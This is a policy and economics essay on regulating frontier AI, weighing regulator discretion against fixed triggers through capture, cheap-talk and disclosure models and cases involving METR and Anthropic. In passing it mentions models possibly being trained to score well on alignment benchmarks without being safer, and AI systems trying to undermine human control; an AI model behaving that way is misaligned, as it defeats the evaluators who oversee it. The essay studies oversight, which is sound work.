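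Political ties were one reason buyers wanted this discretion. When a bidder had ties to the governing party, buyers chose the invitation procedure more often and were willing to shrink a contract further to get it under the threshold. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), confirms that the added discretion benefited firms connected to the party in central government.

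In Szucs's 2017 simulations, the best threshold was around 6 million forints rather than zero. Under a low threshold, buyers who favour inefficient firms have to make their contracts smaller to keep their discretion, so less public money goes to those firms. Gaming limits the damage here, which is unusual. At the actual threshold of 25 million, the harm from discretion was greater than this benefit.

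Szucs estimates that the reform raised the price of public purchases by only about 2 cents per dollar of planned spending, and this doesn't count the staff time that buyers save by skipping an auction. Hungary may also be an unfavourable place to try discretion. Across 33 European countries, prices tend to be higher where officials' choices are more tightly limited in practice, especially when government is effective. This is only a correlation, but it would make sense if competent administrations used their discretion better.

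### Discretion used against a firm

Officials can also use their discretion to hurt a firm. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger government systems. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

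The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. If the armed forces rely on a model, they also rely on whoever can change how it behaves. Anthropic argues that officials punished it for what it said.

Anthropic and the government have each won in court. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's security argument, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

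The government's worry is reasonable, because a customer that depends on a supplier's software is in trouble if the supplier changes it at a bad moment. But any developer that updates its own models has the same power, so this can't be the whole reason for singling out Anthropic. The government could reply that a company that has objected to certain uses is more likely to interfere with them. That may be true, but it makes the company's stated objections part of the evidence against it, which makes it very hard for a court to separate a judgment about risk from a punishment for speech. Officials may also have had both motives.

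The two rulings concern separate designations under separate laws, so both can stand. A firm that successfully challenges the use of one official power may still be subject to another with much the same effect.

The Pentagon was a customer in this dispute and wasn't deciding whether a model was safe to release, but a safety regulator with broad discretion would have a similar opportunity. It could delay the models of a developer that had criticised the government and cite a risk that outsiders couldn't check. In the chip licensing of 2026, officials were accused of being too accommodating to a company. A mechanical trigger leaves much less room for either kind of abuse, but it would miss a supplier that was dangerous in a way nobody had foreseen, which is the main reason for giving security officials so much freedom.

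No one can measure bias from this case the way Tabakovic and Wollmann did from patents, because it involves one company and there is no comparable firm that kept quiet. The evidence about motive has to come from the officials' own words and documents. Courts can examine these, but that takes months, and a developer may lose customers in the meantime.

### From banks and patents to AI models

The studies of banks, factories, patents and contracts all compared many similar decisions, but an AI regulator would make very few. Suppose it approves 63 percent of models in general, but 71.5 percent when the deciding official later joins the developer, which is the gap that Tabakovic and Wollmann found. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 475 decisions of each kind. If the regulator decides on twenty major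 models a year, half of them by officials who later join the developer, collecting that many would take nearly fifty years. A bias as large as the one at the patent office could therefore affect every important decision about AI without ever being detected statistically.

The outcomes of AI regulation would also be harder to observe. Researchers can check decisions about banks, pollution and patents against bank failures, smokestack readings and later citations. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, could compare lenient examiners' ratings with what later happened to the banks. But nobody learns what a dangerous AI model would have done if a regulator blocks it, and a wrongly approved model may cause no visible harm for years. If a regulator wrongly approved ten models, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, there would be an 82 percent chance that no disaster happened and the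 regulator's record looked excellent.

The motives are more likely to carry over to AI than the percentages. Staff who test AI models for a government can often earn far more at a developer, as patent examiners can at a law firm. Testers also have fewer potential employers than examiners do, so a tester who annoys one leading developer loses a larger share of the possible jobs. But patent examiners decide so many cases that their supervisors hardly look at them, while an AI agency with only twenty decisions a year could have several people check each one.

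Local loyalty may also make regulators lenient. Several leading developers are based in California, and a state official enforcing the frontier AI law there would have some of the same reasons to go easy on them as a bank examiner has in a state with high unemployment. If federal officials applied a similar standard, developers could soon learn which regulator was easier to satisfy.

The Gujarat result applies only partly to AI. Officials there did better than chance because they had some independent idea of which plants were dirty. A new AI agency would have few past cases to learn from, so its suspicions might be little better than a random draw. If so, it would lose less than the Gujarat officials would by choosing what to examine at random, and developers couldn't persuade it to pass over their models.

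Agarwal and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would have assigned the same bank to both supervisors at once, and they used the rota as a substitute. That experiment is possible with AI because models are easy to copy. Two teams could test identical copies at the same time without seeing each other's results. Testing even a few models this way might show a large difference in strictness, since differences between the copies couldn't explain it. The comparison would not show whether both teams were too lenient. To check that, somebody could train a model to have a dangerous ability, hide the ability, and see which team, if either, finds it.

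## What changes when developers hold the expertise

A researcher who hides a dangerous ability in a model knows what testers should find, but a regulator examining a developer's newest model does not. The people who built the model know the most about it, and the regulator has to go to them for copies, tools, explanations and often recruits.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how capture can result when policymakers sensibly recognise their own ignorance and ask experts, most of whom work for large technology companies with an interest in the answer. This need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes. In the Laffont–Tirole model, the agency finds proof and then decides whether to hide it, but an official who depends on the developer may be honest and never find the proof.

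### Where the dependence comes from

Regulators depend on developers most obviously for access. They can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over, and read internal results only if the developer shares them. The terms of access have varied widely for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own account of the risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. A reviewer in that position can find weak reasoning in a report but not a test result that the report leaves out. In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that another METR team was getting "employee-like access", partly to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company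 know.

Even with full access, a regulator needs a test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks. A regulator without its own method will probably borrow the developer's, and even if it runs the test honestly, it can still miss whatever the developer didn't think to look for.

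Interpreting the results also takes expertise. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used its models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had already studied how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An agency without that experience might well have accepted the figures.

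A developer can also weaken oversight by supplying too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner describes how firms can gain control over American rulemaking by sending agencies more technical material than the agencies, or the public groups watching them, can process. Even an honest agency then has to rely on the firm's own summary.

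Regulators also depend on developers for staff. An agency that needs people who understand frontier models has to recruit from a small pool, many of whom work at the developers, and people also leave government to join developers. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the British minister for AI about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted what her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), calls a global lobbying role at Anthropic, and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah saw a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. The letter doesn't allege that any had passed, and ARIA isn't a regulator. But a government with few experts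 will find such overlaps hard to avoid, because the people who could replace a conflicted adviser often have similar ties.

Before testing starts, someone has to decide which risks to test for. If developers publish most of the research on what their models might do, an agency that reads it carefully may prepare well for the risks they study and badly for the others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* expects industries threatened by AI, including education, health care, financial services, law and the media, to press a central regulator too. An agency that heard only from those industries could end up with an equally lopsided list of risks.

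### Interviews and press reports

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about industry influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a means of influence, thirteen advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. They worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

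In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture from the literature and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common types were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and evasion of existing law, including contentious interpretations of copyright and privacy rules.

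Neither design can show that the influence changed a decision. An expert may know that a company lobbied an official without knowing what the official would otherwise have done. The 249 cases are passages that fit a pattern, so heavier summit coverage would raise the total even if every official ignored the lobbyists. Some of the arguments may also be right. Regulation does sometimes stifle innovation, and a company that says so may be giving useful advice.

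By the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set, both studies mostly document motive and effort. They may also miss the dependence that matters most to a technical regulator, because reporters who cover speeches about red tape are unlikely to hear about a meeting where an official agrees to use the company's own test. To show causation, a researcher would need something like the rota of bank examiners, with similar decisions that differ only in how much the officials relied on the firm.

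### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that are free to make and impossible to verify. The standard model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), shows how much a listener can learn from such claims when the expert making them has a stake in the listener's decision.

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows it. The regulator wants to set strictness equal to the risk, while the developer always wants it 10 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the level it wants. If the regulator believed the precise number it was given, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50. If the regulator learned to add 10, the developer would report 40.

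A regulator can sometimes believe a developer's vague claim about risk even when it couldn't believe a precise one. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high". The regulator takes "low" to mean a risk between 0 and 70 and sets the strictness at 35, the middle of that range. It takes "high" to mean 70 to 100 and sets the strictness at 85. A developer whose risk is exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, halfway between 35 and 85, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. With a lower risk it prefers 35, and with a higher risk it prefers 85. The developer therefore has no reason to lie, and the regulator's typical error falls from about 29 to about 18.

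With a bias of b, the boundary between the two words is at 50 + 2b. A bias of 20 moves it to 90, so that "high" covers only the most dangerous tenth of models. At 25 it reaches 100, and no developer would ever say "high". A developer whose bias is a quarter of the range or more can therefore convey nothing credible, however much it knows. With smaller biases, the developer can use more words. The largest number of distinct claims, N, is the largest whole number for which

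2N(N − 1)b < 100,

which gives three for a bias of 5 and five for a bias of 2.

This also hurts the developer. A developer with a harmless model and a bias of 30 can't persuade the regulator that the model is harmless, so the developer gets the same strictness of 50 as everyone else.

The exact figure of a quarter depends on assuming that all risks are equally likely and that losses are squared, and nobody can measure a real developer's bias on this scale. The model also leaves out things that deter lying. A developer deals with the same regulator for years, and a false statement of fact may be a crime. But much of what a developer tells a regulator is opinion, such as a belief that a risk is acceptably low, and proving that someone didn't hold an opinion is very hard.

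### Evidence that a firm can withhold

A regulator can learn from verifiable evidence even when a developer withholds it. Paul Milgrom set out the reasoning in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose every developer has an authenticated test result that reveals its model's risk, and can either show it or withhold it. Suppose also that risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the regulator assumed an average risk of 50 for developers who stayed silent, every developer with a lower risk would show its result. The average among the silent developers would then be 75, so those between 50 and 75 would show theirs too. The average among the rest would rise to 87.5, and so on until only the developers with the highest risk had nothing to gain by disclosing. A sceptical regulator therefore learns nearly everything, even from developers whose unsupported claims would be worthless.

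This works only if the regulator knows that the developer has a result. If a quarter of developers never ran the test and can't prove it, the process stops at about 67. Developers with results above 67 stay silent, and the regulator can't tell them from the untested ones. Half of the silent developers have no result and an average risk of 50, and the other half have bad results and an average risk of about 83. The regulator treats them all as having a risk of 67, which is too lenient for a developer with a result of 95 and too harsh for most of those who never ran the test.

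A legal duty to run the test and register it would remove this excuse. Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, because a log that shows how dangerous a model is may also show a competitor how to build one. If developers with good results also have this reason to withhold their logs, withholding them is much weaker evidence of risk.

### Evidence that firms never produce

A firm may also avoid learning things it would not want to reveal. Leitner and Yilmaz (2016), in *Regulating a Model*, study a bank that decides which risk models to build and which to reveal. In their main example, with the amounts scaled up here, the bank owes $100 million and is considering a project that costs $100 million. The project's prospects depend on which of four equally likely states occurs.

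| State | Chance of success | Total gain ($ million) | Shareholders' gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −80 | −17 |
| 2 | 40% | −20 | 22 |
| 3 | 40% | −20 | −8 |
| 4 | 80% | 60 | 60 |

Shareholders gain in state 2 because the bank's lenders bear much of the loss if the project fails. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in state 4. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a crude one that shows only whether it is state 1, but the regulator can't build either.

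Suppose the regulator sees every model the bank builds. If the bank builds the detailed model, the regulator allows the project only in state 4, and shareholders gain $15 million on average. If the bank builds only the crude one, the regulator allows the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because their combined value is positive, and shareholders gain $18.5 million on average. The bank therefore builds only the crude model, and the average total gain is $5 million.

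If the regulator instead promises not to look for a second model, the bank can build both a crude model and a detailed one. It shows the regulator the crude model, uses the detailed one itself, and skips the project in state 3, where shareholders would lose money. The total gain rises to $10 million, so the regulator gets a better result by not looking. The gain would be $15 million if the regulator could make the bank build the detailed model and show it.

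Leitner and Yilmaz find that complete monitoring is best when the bank's own benefit from information is either very large or very small. If the benefit is very large, the bank will produce the information even under complete monitoring. A bank that benefits very little will produce it only if the regulator promises to see almost none of it, so the regulator gains little by making that promise. In between, the regulator may do better to monitor less.

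For AI, this suggests that regulators can safely inspect the measurements developers need for their own engineering, such as scores for general ability. Regulators should worry more about tests that would mainly delay a product, because developers may stop running them. A law can order a particular test, which the regulator in the model can't do, but it can't easily make an engineer follow up a worrying hunch or write it down. Leitner and Yilmaz also find that banks produce more information when public models are better, which is a reason for governments to develop their own tests.

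Real banks do seem to choose what to show. Besides the German evidence, Leitner and Yilmaz cite a 2014 study by Plosser and Santos of large American banks that had made loans jointly. The banks reported systematically different risks for the same loan, and those with less capital reported lower probabilities of default.

A regulator that can't trust firms' statements might try to learn from their actions. Kotowski and colleagues show when this works. In one of their examples, with the numbers scaled up, a precaution is worth 50 to the public and costs some firms 10 and others 100. The share of low-cost firms could be anything from none to all. A rule that requires the precaution would cost 55 per firm on average, so the best rule requires nothing and produces no gain. Under a standard, the low-cost firms take the precaution and the others wait. The regulator then makes it compulsory if more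 than 55 percent of firms have taken it. Firms that guessed wrong pay 5 to adjust, and the public still gains 7.6 per firm on average.

A single large firm can hold back on precautions to make its costs look high, so in the basic version of the model its conduct reveals nothing about its actual costs. Its conduct can reveal something about them if the firm has many levels of precaution to choose from instead of two.

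Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is probably closer to the single-firm case. In the model, the regulator already knows what the precaution is worth. An AI regulator knows less, because that value depends on how dangerous the AI system is, and the developer knows more about that too.

### METR's work at Anthropic

One of the most detailed outside investigations of a frontier developer shows how far access and expertise can reduce these problems. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

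Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They also thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, though they were very uncertain about this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

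The investigators saw the redacted evidence, so the redactions did not weaken their judgment. But everyone else had to rely on METR, which in turn relied on what Anthropic had agreed to show it. METR marked the redactions, so readers know that something is missing. They can't infer that it was bad news, because a company with nothing alarming to hide would also want to keep its research methods from competitors. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion that went further than Anthropic's own public statement in August, which is some evidence against the most suspicious reading of the redactions.

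Cotra's argument for publishing evidence is strongest here. If evaluators can share only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated well, and a company could get away with choosing friendly ones. If reports are heavily redacted, a rigorous evaluator's might look much the same as a lenient one's. METR's earlier criticism of Anthropic's February report makes it less likely to be lenient, but this is a judgment about METR's character and wouldn't apply to another organisation. After a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR warned that its own practices would not have been robust to a developer trying to game them. In that review, METR had used a checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm the most important assumptions, and it could not publish the answers.

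Legislators have faced the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

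Byrne seems to have the stronger argument. The risk that a competitor will read the evidence is a reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that promises confidentiality. Even with confidential access, the committee would still need someone who could interpret the evidence. METR reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

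### Dependence under a fixed trigger

A legislature that replaces the regulator's judgment with a fixed trigger will probably still rely on developers, both for the figures and in choosing where to set the threshold. In September 2026, the business committee proposed to ask four large AI companies whether they should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). A trigger based on the companies' own figures would leave much of that decision with them.

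Anthropic's measurement of its own acceleration illustrates how much room a number can leave for interpretation. In its public report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, though it said a figure above 2x was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

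Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that by November, Cotra thought a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

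A law could impose new duties on any developer whose research had doubled in speed. METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores puts the speedup at 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 from uncertainty in the scores alone. Other assumptions about task difficulty give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Whoever picks the assumption would therefore decide whether the law applies, without having to lie. A count of training compute leaves less room for this, even when developers report it themselves.

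Legislatures cannot verify most of the advice developers give about where to set a threshold. A developer can show what its present models do, but not what a model at some future threshold would do, and it will usually prefer a higher threshold. Consulting several developers helps if their interests differ. For example, a company that is behind may support strict treatment of the leaders. Consultation helps less when they all want the same thing, such as a threshold that none of them will reach for two years.

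Developers who hide evidence from a regulator can get riskier models past the law than developers who give a legislature bad advice about where to set a trigger. Suppose developers release twenty models a year, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the public would be best off if the law restricted the eight above 60. If developers persuade the legislature to set the trigger at 70, and the measured number otherwise tracks the risk, the two models with risks between 60 and 70 go unrestricted each year. If a regulator instead judges each model, and developers hide the decisive evidence in a quarter of the dangerous cases, two models also go unrestricted, but their risks could be anywhere between 60 and 100. Those risks may well be near the top, because the developers with the worst results have the most reason to hide them.

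The misplaced threshold does limited harm each year, but the same error recurs until someone changes the number. After ten years, twenty models have got through. A regulator could correct its mistakes sooner if it found out about them, but with AI it often wouldn't find out. The threshold is also public, so an outside scientist who reads the statute and thinks 70 is too high can argue for 60. If a regulator's file lacks a crucial log, the developer may be the only one who knows.

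The comparison changes if developers can also distort the number. A model with a risk of 95 may then stay under a trigger set at 70, and every developer can do the same. How likely this is depends on what the regulator needs to know to check the number. Compute is fairly easy to check, but the regulator can check a test of dangerous abilities, or an estimate of how fast research is going, only if it has people who could have made the judgment themselves. Triggers based on these measures therefore do very little to reduce the expertise the regulator needs.

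A regulator with discretion can also treat an unexplained gap in the evidence as a bad sign and delay the release until the developer fills it. A fixed trigger is unaffected by missing evidence unless its drafters included a penalty for failing to report it. A threshold of 2 would have let a reported 1.97 pass. A regulator could have asked why Anthropic's private report was less certain than the public one, but only if it had seen both.

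## Comparing the two failures: how much discretion to grant

Gaming and capture both do damage by leaving AI models with requirements that don't fit their risk. A legislature can therefore, in principle, compare the two on a single scale. Nobody has measured the quantities involved for AI, so the numbers in this comparison are illustrative.

### A fixed requirement against a biased expert

Let strictness run from 0, for release without conditions, to 1, for a ban. Each model has a level of strictness that would be best for the public, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The loss on a model is the square of the gap between the actual level and the best one, so an error of 0.4 produces four times the loss of an error of 0.2.

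A fixed requirement that treats every model alike does best at a strictness of 0.5, where the loss averages 1/12, or about 0.083. Now suppose a regulator knows the right strictness for every model but always prefers to be laxer by b, the regulator's bias. The loss is then b² on every model. At b = 0.2 it is 0.04, about half the loss from the fixed requirement. At b = 0.4 it is 0.16, nearly twice that loss. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29, so a fairly lax regulator is still better than a requirement that ignores differences between models.

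Bounded discretion does better than both. Suppose the legislature sets a minimum strictness, m, which the regulator may exceed but not undercut. The regulator applies the minimum whenever the right strictness is below m + b, because in those cases it would like to go lower. The right strictness for that group of models averages (m + b)/2, and the best single requirement for any group is its average. The minimum is therefore at its best when m = (m + b)/2, which gives m = b. Models whose right strictness is below 2b now get a strictness of b and contribute 2b³/3 to the average loss. The remaining models, a share of 1 − 2b, lose b² each as before. The total is

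b² − 4b³/3.

| Regulator's bias | Fixed requirement | Regulator only advises | Free discretion | Discretion above a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

At a bias of 0.4, free discretion is worse than the fixed requirement, while discretion above a minimum is slightly better than the fixed requirement. At 0.5 the best minimum is 0.5, and the regulator never wants to exceed it, so bounded discretion has become the fixed requirement. (The formula for free discretion lets strictness fall below zero. Ruling that out would lower the 0.160 to about 0.117 without changing the order.)

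In the advice column, the legislature makes each decision itself after asking the regulator, whose claims are as hard to verify as the developer's were in the cheap-talk example. The figures come from formulas in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026), which concerns a company's headquarters and a regional manager who wants too much capacity. At a bias of 0.1, a legislature that asks for advice loses three times as much as one that lets the regulator decide, because the regulator can credibly give it only a coarse answer. Keeping the formal decision in the legislature is therefore a poor protection against a slightly biased agency.

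### How far the result extends

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1977 that, under the assumptions used here, the best way to limit an informed but biased expert is to permit a continuous range of decisions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extends this to other cases, provided that the expert's preferences are close enough to those of whoever sets the limits. These results apply where the legislature doesn't pay the expert according to the decision, so they address a different remedy from the rewards in the Laffont–Tirole model. Like those rewards, though, a minimum reduces a developer's stake. At b = 0.4, capturing a faithful regulator would lower average strictness by 0.4 without the minimum, but by only 0.16 with it.

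A minimum can also make the regulator less expert. With a bias of 0.4 and a minimum of 0.4, the regulator applies the minimum to four models in five, whatever its staff discover. It therefore has little reason to pay for specialists who can test models properly.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, study this problem with an expert who starts out ignorant and chooses how much effort to put into learning the facts. The best limits on the expert's discretion sometimes rule out the decision an ignorant expert would make, along with those close to it. For an AI regulator, that might mean a choice between the legal minimum and a much stricter requirement, with nothing in between. An agency that hadn't investigated would be uncomfortable with either choice, so it would have more reason to find out which was right. The drawback is that some models belong in the middle, and even an agency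 that had investigated would have to treat them too strictly or too laxly.

### A regulator of unknown loyalty

A legislature rarely knows how biased its regulator will be, especially before it has appointed anyone. In *Delegation and Discretion*, Armstrong (1995) asks how much freedom to give an agent whose preferences are uncertain. The main result is that a more reliable agent should get a wider range of permitted decisions. An agent is more reliable if, whatever the facts, it is less likely to stray far from the decision the legislature would have made.

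Suppose the regulator has a one in four chance of being captured and too lax by 0.4, and is otherwise faithful. Free discretion then produces an average loss of 0.04. The best minimum in this model is the square root of the average squared laxity, here 0.2, and it reduces the average loss to 0.024. If the chance of capture were one in sixteen, the best minimum would be only 0.1. If the regulator turns out to be faithful, either minimum subjects some harmless models to stricter treatment than anyone thinks they need.

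Armstrong's analysis applies even if a regulator has taken no favours. British regulators of the time clearly differed in how they treated their industries, and Armstrong thought honest differences of opinion were a more likely explanation than industry pressure alone. The analysis also covers incompetence, since a regulator that makes large random mistakes needs tighter limits too. A legislature could therefore justify a minimum for a new AI agency without accusing its staff of anything.

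The limits need only cover the direction in which the agent is likely to err. Governments worry more about people driving too fast than too slowly, so they set a maximum speed and usually no minimum. If the only danger is that an AI regulator will be too lax, a minimum level of strictness is enough. A regulator that might punish a developer for its opinions, as Anthropic accuses the Pentagon of doing, would need an upper limit too. In an American example that Armstrong mentions, the Federal Communications Commission chose the productivity figure in AT&T's price cap, but within upper and lower bounds that the government had set.

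All of this assumes that the regulator is at least stricter with more dangerous models. If its strictness depended on something unrelated to risk, such as a developer's political connections, the legislature would usually do better to set a fixed requirement itself.

Armstrong also suggests employing several agents and averaging their recommendations. If two officials each have an independent one-in-four chance of being too lax by 0.4, averaging their decisions reduces the loss under free discretion from 0.04 to 0.025, and the best minimum falls from 0.2 to about 0.16. But if both officials rely on the same developer's test, they will tend to make the same mistake, and averaging helps little.

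Another possibility is to offer different regulators different terms, in the hope that their choices will reveal their loyalties. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that it is best to set one limit for everyone if large errors are sufficiently harmful.

### Triggers with errors and regulators without experts

The comparison so far has assumed that the fixed requirement is the same for every model and that the regulator knows all the facts. A mechanical trigger can do better than a single requirement because it responds to a measured number, and a real regulator will do worse than one that knows everything.

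Suppose strictness follows a metric that has a random error of typical size s, and gaming lowers the number by a further g. The trigger's average loss is then s² + g². Here g excludes any known amount by which all developers lower their numbers, because the legislature could add that amount back. If the regulator is too lax by b and also makes random errors of typical size r, its average loss is b² + r².

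| Situation | Trigger's s and g | Trigger's loss | Regulator's b and r | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator has its own experts | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Regulator depends on developers but can check the metric | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.2 and 0.15 | 0.063 |
| Regulator depends on developers and can't check the metric | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.2 and 0.15 | 0.063 |

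A regulator with its own experts does much better than a fixed trigger. If the regulator depends on developers, its random errors increase and it also becomes laxer, even if its officials are honest, because the evidence that developers withhold is mostly unfavourable. A fixed trigger is then the better choice, as long as somebody can still check the number it uses.

When nobody outside the company can check the trigger, developers can game it more heavily, and the dependent regulator is again the better option, as in the last row. With these numbers, the ranking changes when g reaches 0.15. A count of training compute probably belongs in the middle row, and a test of dangerous abilities that the developer runs on its own model belongs in the last.

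When a regulator lacks expertise, the legislature should choose triggers if dependence on developers does more harm to the regulator's judgment than to the measurements the triggers rely on, and discretion if it does more harm to the measurements.

A minimum also reduces the dependent regulator's loss. Suppose this regulator is equally likely to be too lax by 0.05 or by 0.35, which is the same as an average laxity of 0.2 with an error of 0.15. The best minimum is 0.25, which reduces the loss from 0.063 to about 0.038, below the trigger's loss in either row. The minimum applies to every model, so developers cannot avoid it by lowering a number, but harmless models also face a strictness of 0.25.

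### When the firm can't pay for the damage

The calculation treats every error of the same size alike, but a regulator's laxity does less harm if the firm has its own reasons to be careful. Hiriart and Martimort (2012), in *How much discretion for risk regulators?*, study firms whose activities could injure third parties. Firms can reduce the risk of an accident by taking care, but nobody can verify how much they take. A legislature delegates regulation to an agency that knows more about the potential harm but is too favourable to the industry. Hiriart and Martimort conclude that the agency should have full discretion if the firm is solvent and partial discretion if it isn't.

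Liability law offers one way to understand this condition. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $150 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $200 million on average. A developer that would have to pay for the whole accident gains from adding the safeguard even if the agency is lenient. A developer with only $5 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $50 million on average. It won't add the safeguard unless it is forced to, so the agency's leniency matters much more.

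In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether AI companies could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but many start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. These judgments rest on company finances from 2025, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues were already growing very quickly.

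Solvency also depends on the size of the accident. A company that can easily pay $20 billion may be unable to pay for a catastrophe costing a trillion, and money can't compensate people for some of the harms frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. Insurance doesn't cover the shortfall, since Trout expects existing policies to exclude losses from war-like acts and critical infrastructure failures, and to have limits far too low for a catastrophe.

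Hiriart and Martimort's condition therefore seems to support different amounts of discretion for different risks, even within one company. A large developer can pay for ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that costs its customers money, so a pro-industry regulator with full discretion over those harms may do little damage. No developer could pay for a catastrophe, so the case for limiting the regulator's discretion over catastrophic risks is much stronger.

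### Fixed limits for a faithful regulator

A legislature may also want to restrict an unbiased regulator. *Rules vs. discretion in times of financial innovation* (Freixas and Parigi, 2009) shows how this can happen in banking, where new products make it hard for outsiders to see what a bank is doing.

In the model, a bank can hold a safe asset, invest in an ordinary risky project, or invest in a newer one that is worth more if the managers look after it properly. Investors can't see which project the managers choose or how much attention they give it. The managers do their work only if the bank has enough of its own capital at stake, and the newer project requires more capital because its novelty gives them more opportunities to take money for themselves. The best limits on what a bank may invest in therefore depend on its capital. A bank with plenty of capital may invest in anything, one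 with a moderate amount may not invest in the newer project, and one with little may hold only the safe asset.

Ordinary capital requirements can't achieve the same result here, because they would push a weak bank to hold more of the safe asset. That would lower the profit from looking after the risky project, so the managers would have less reason to do it.

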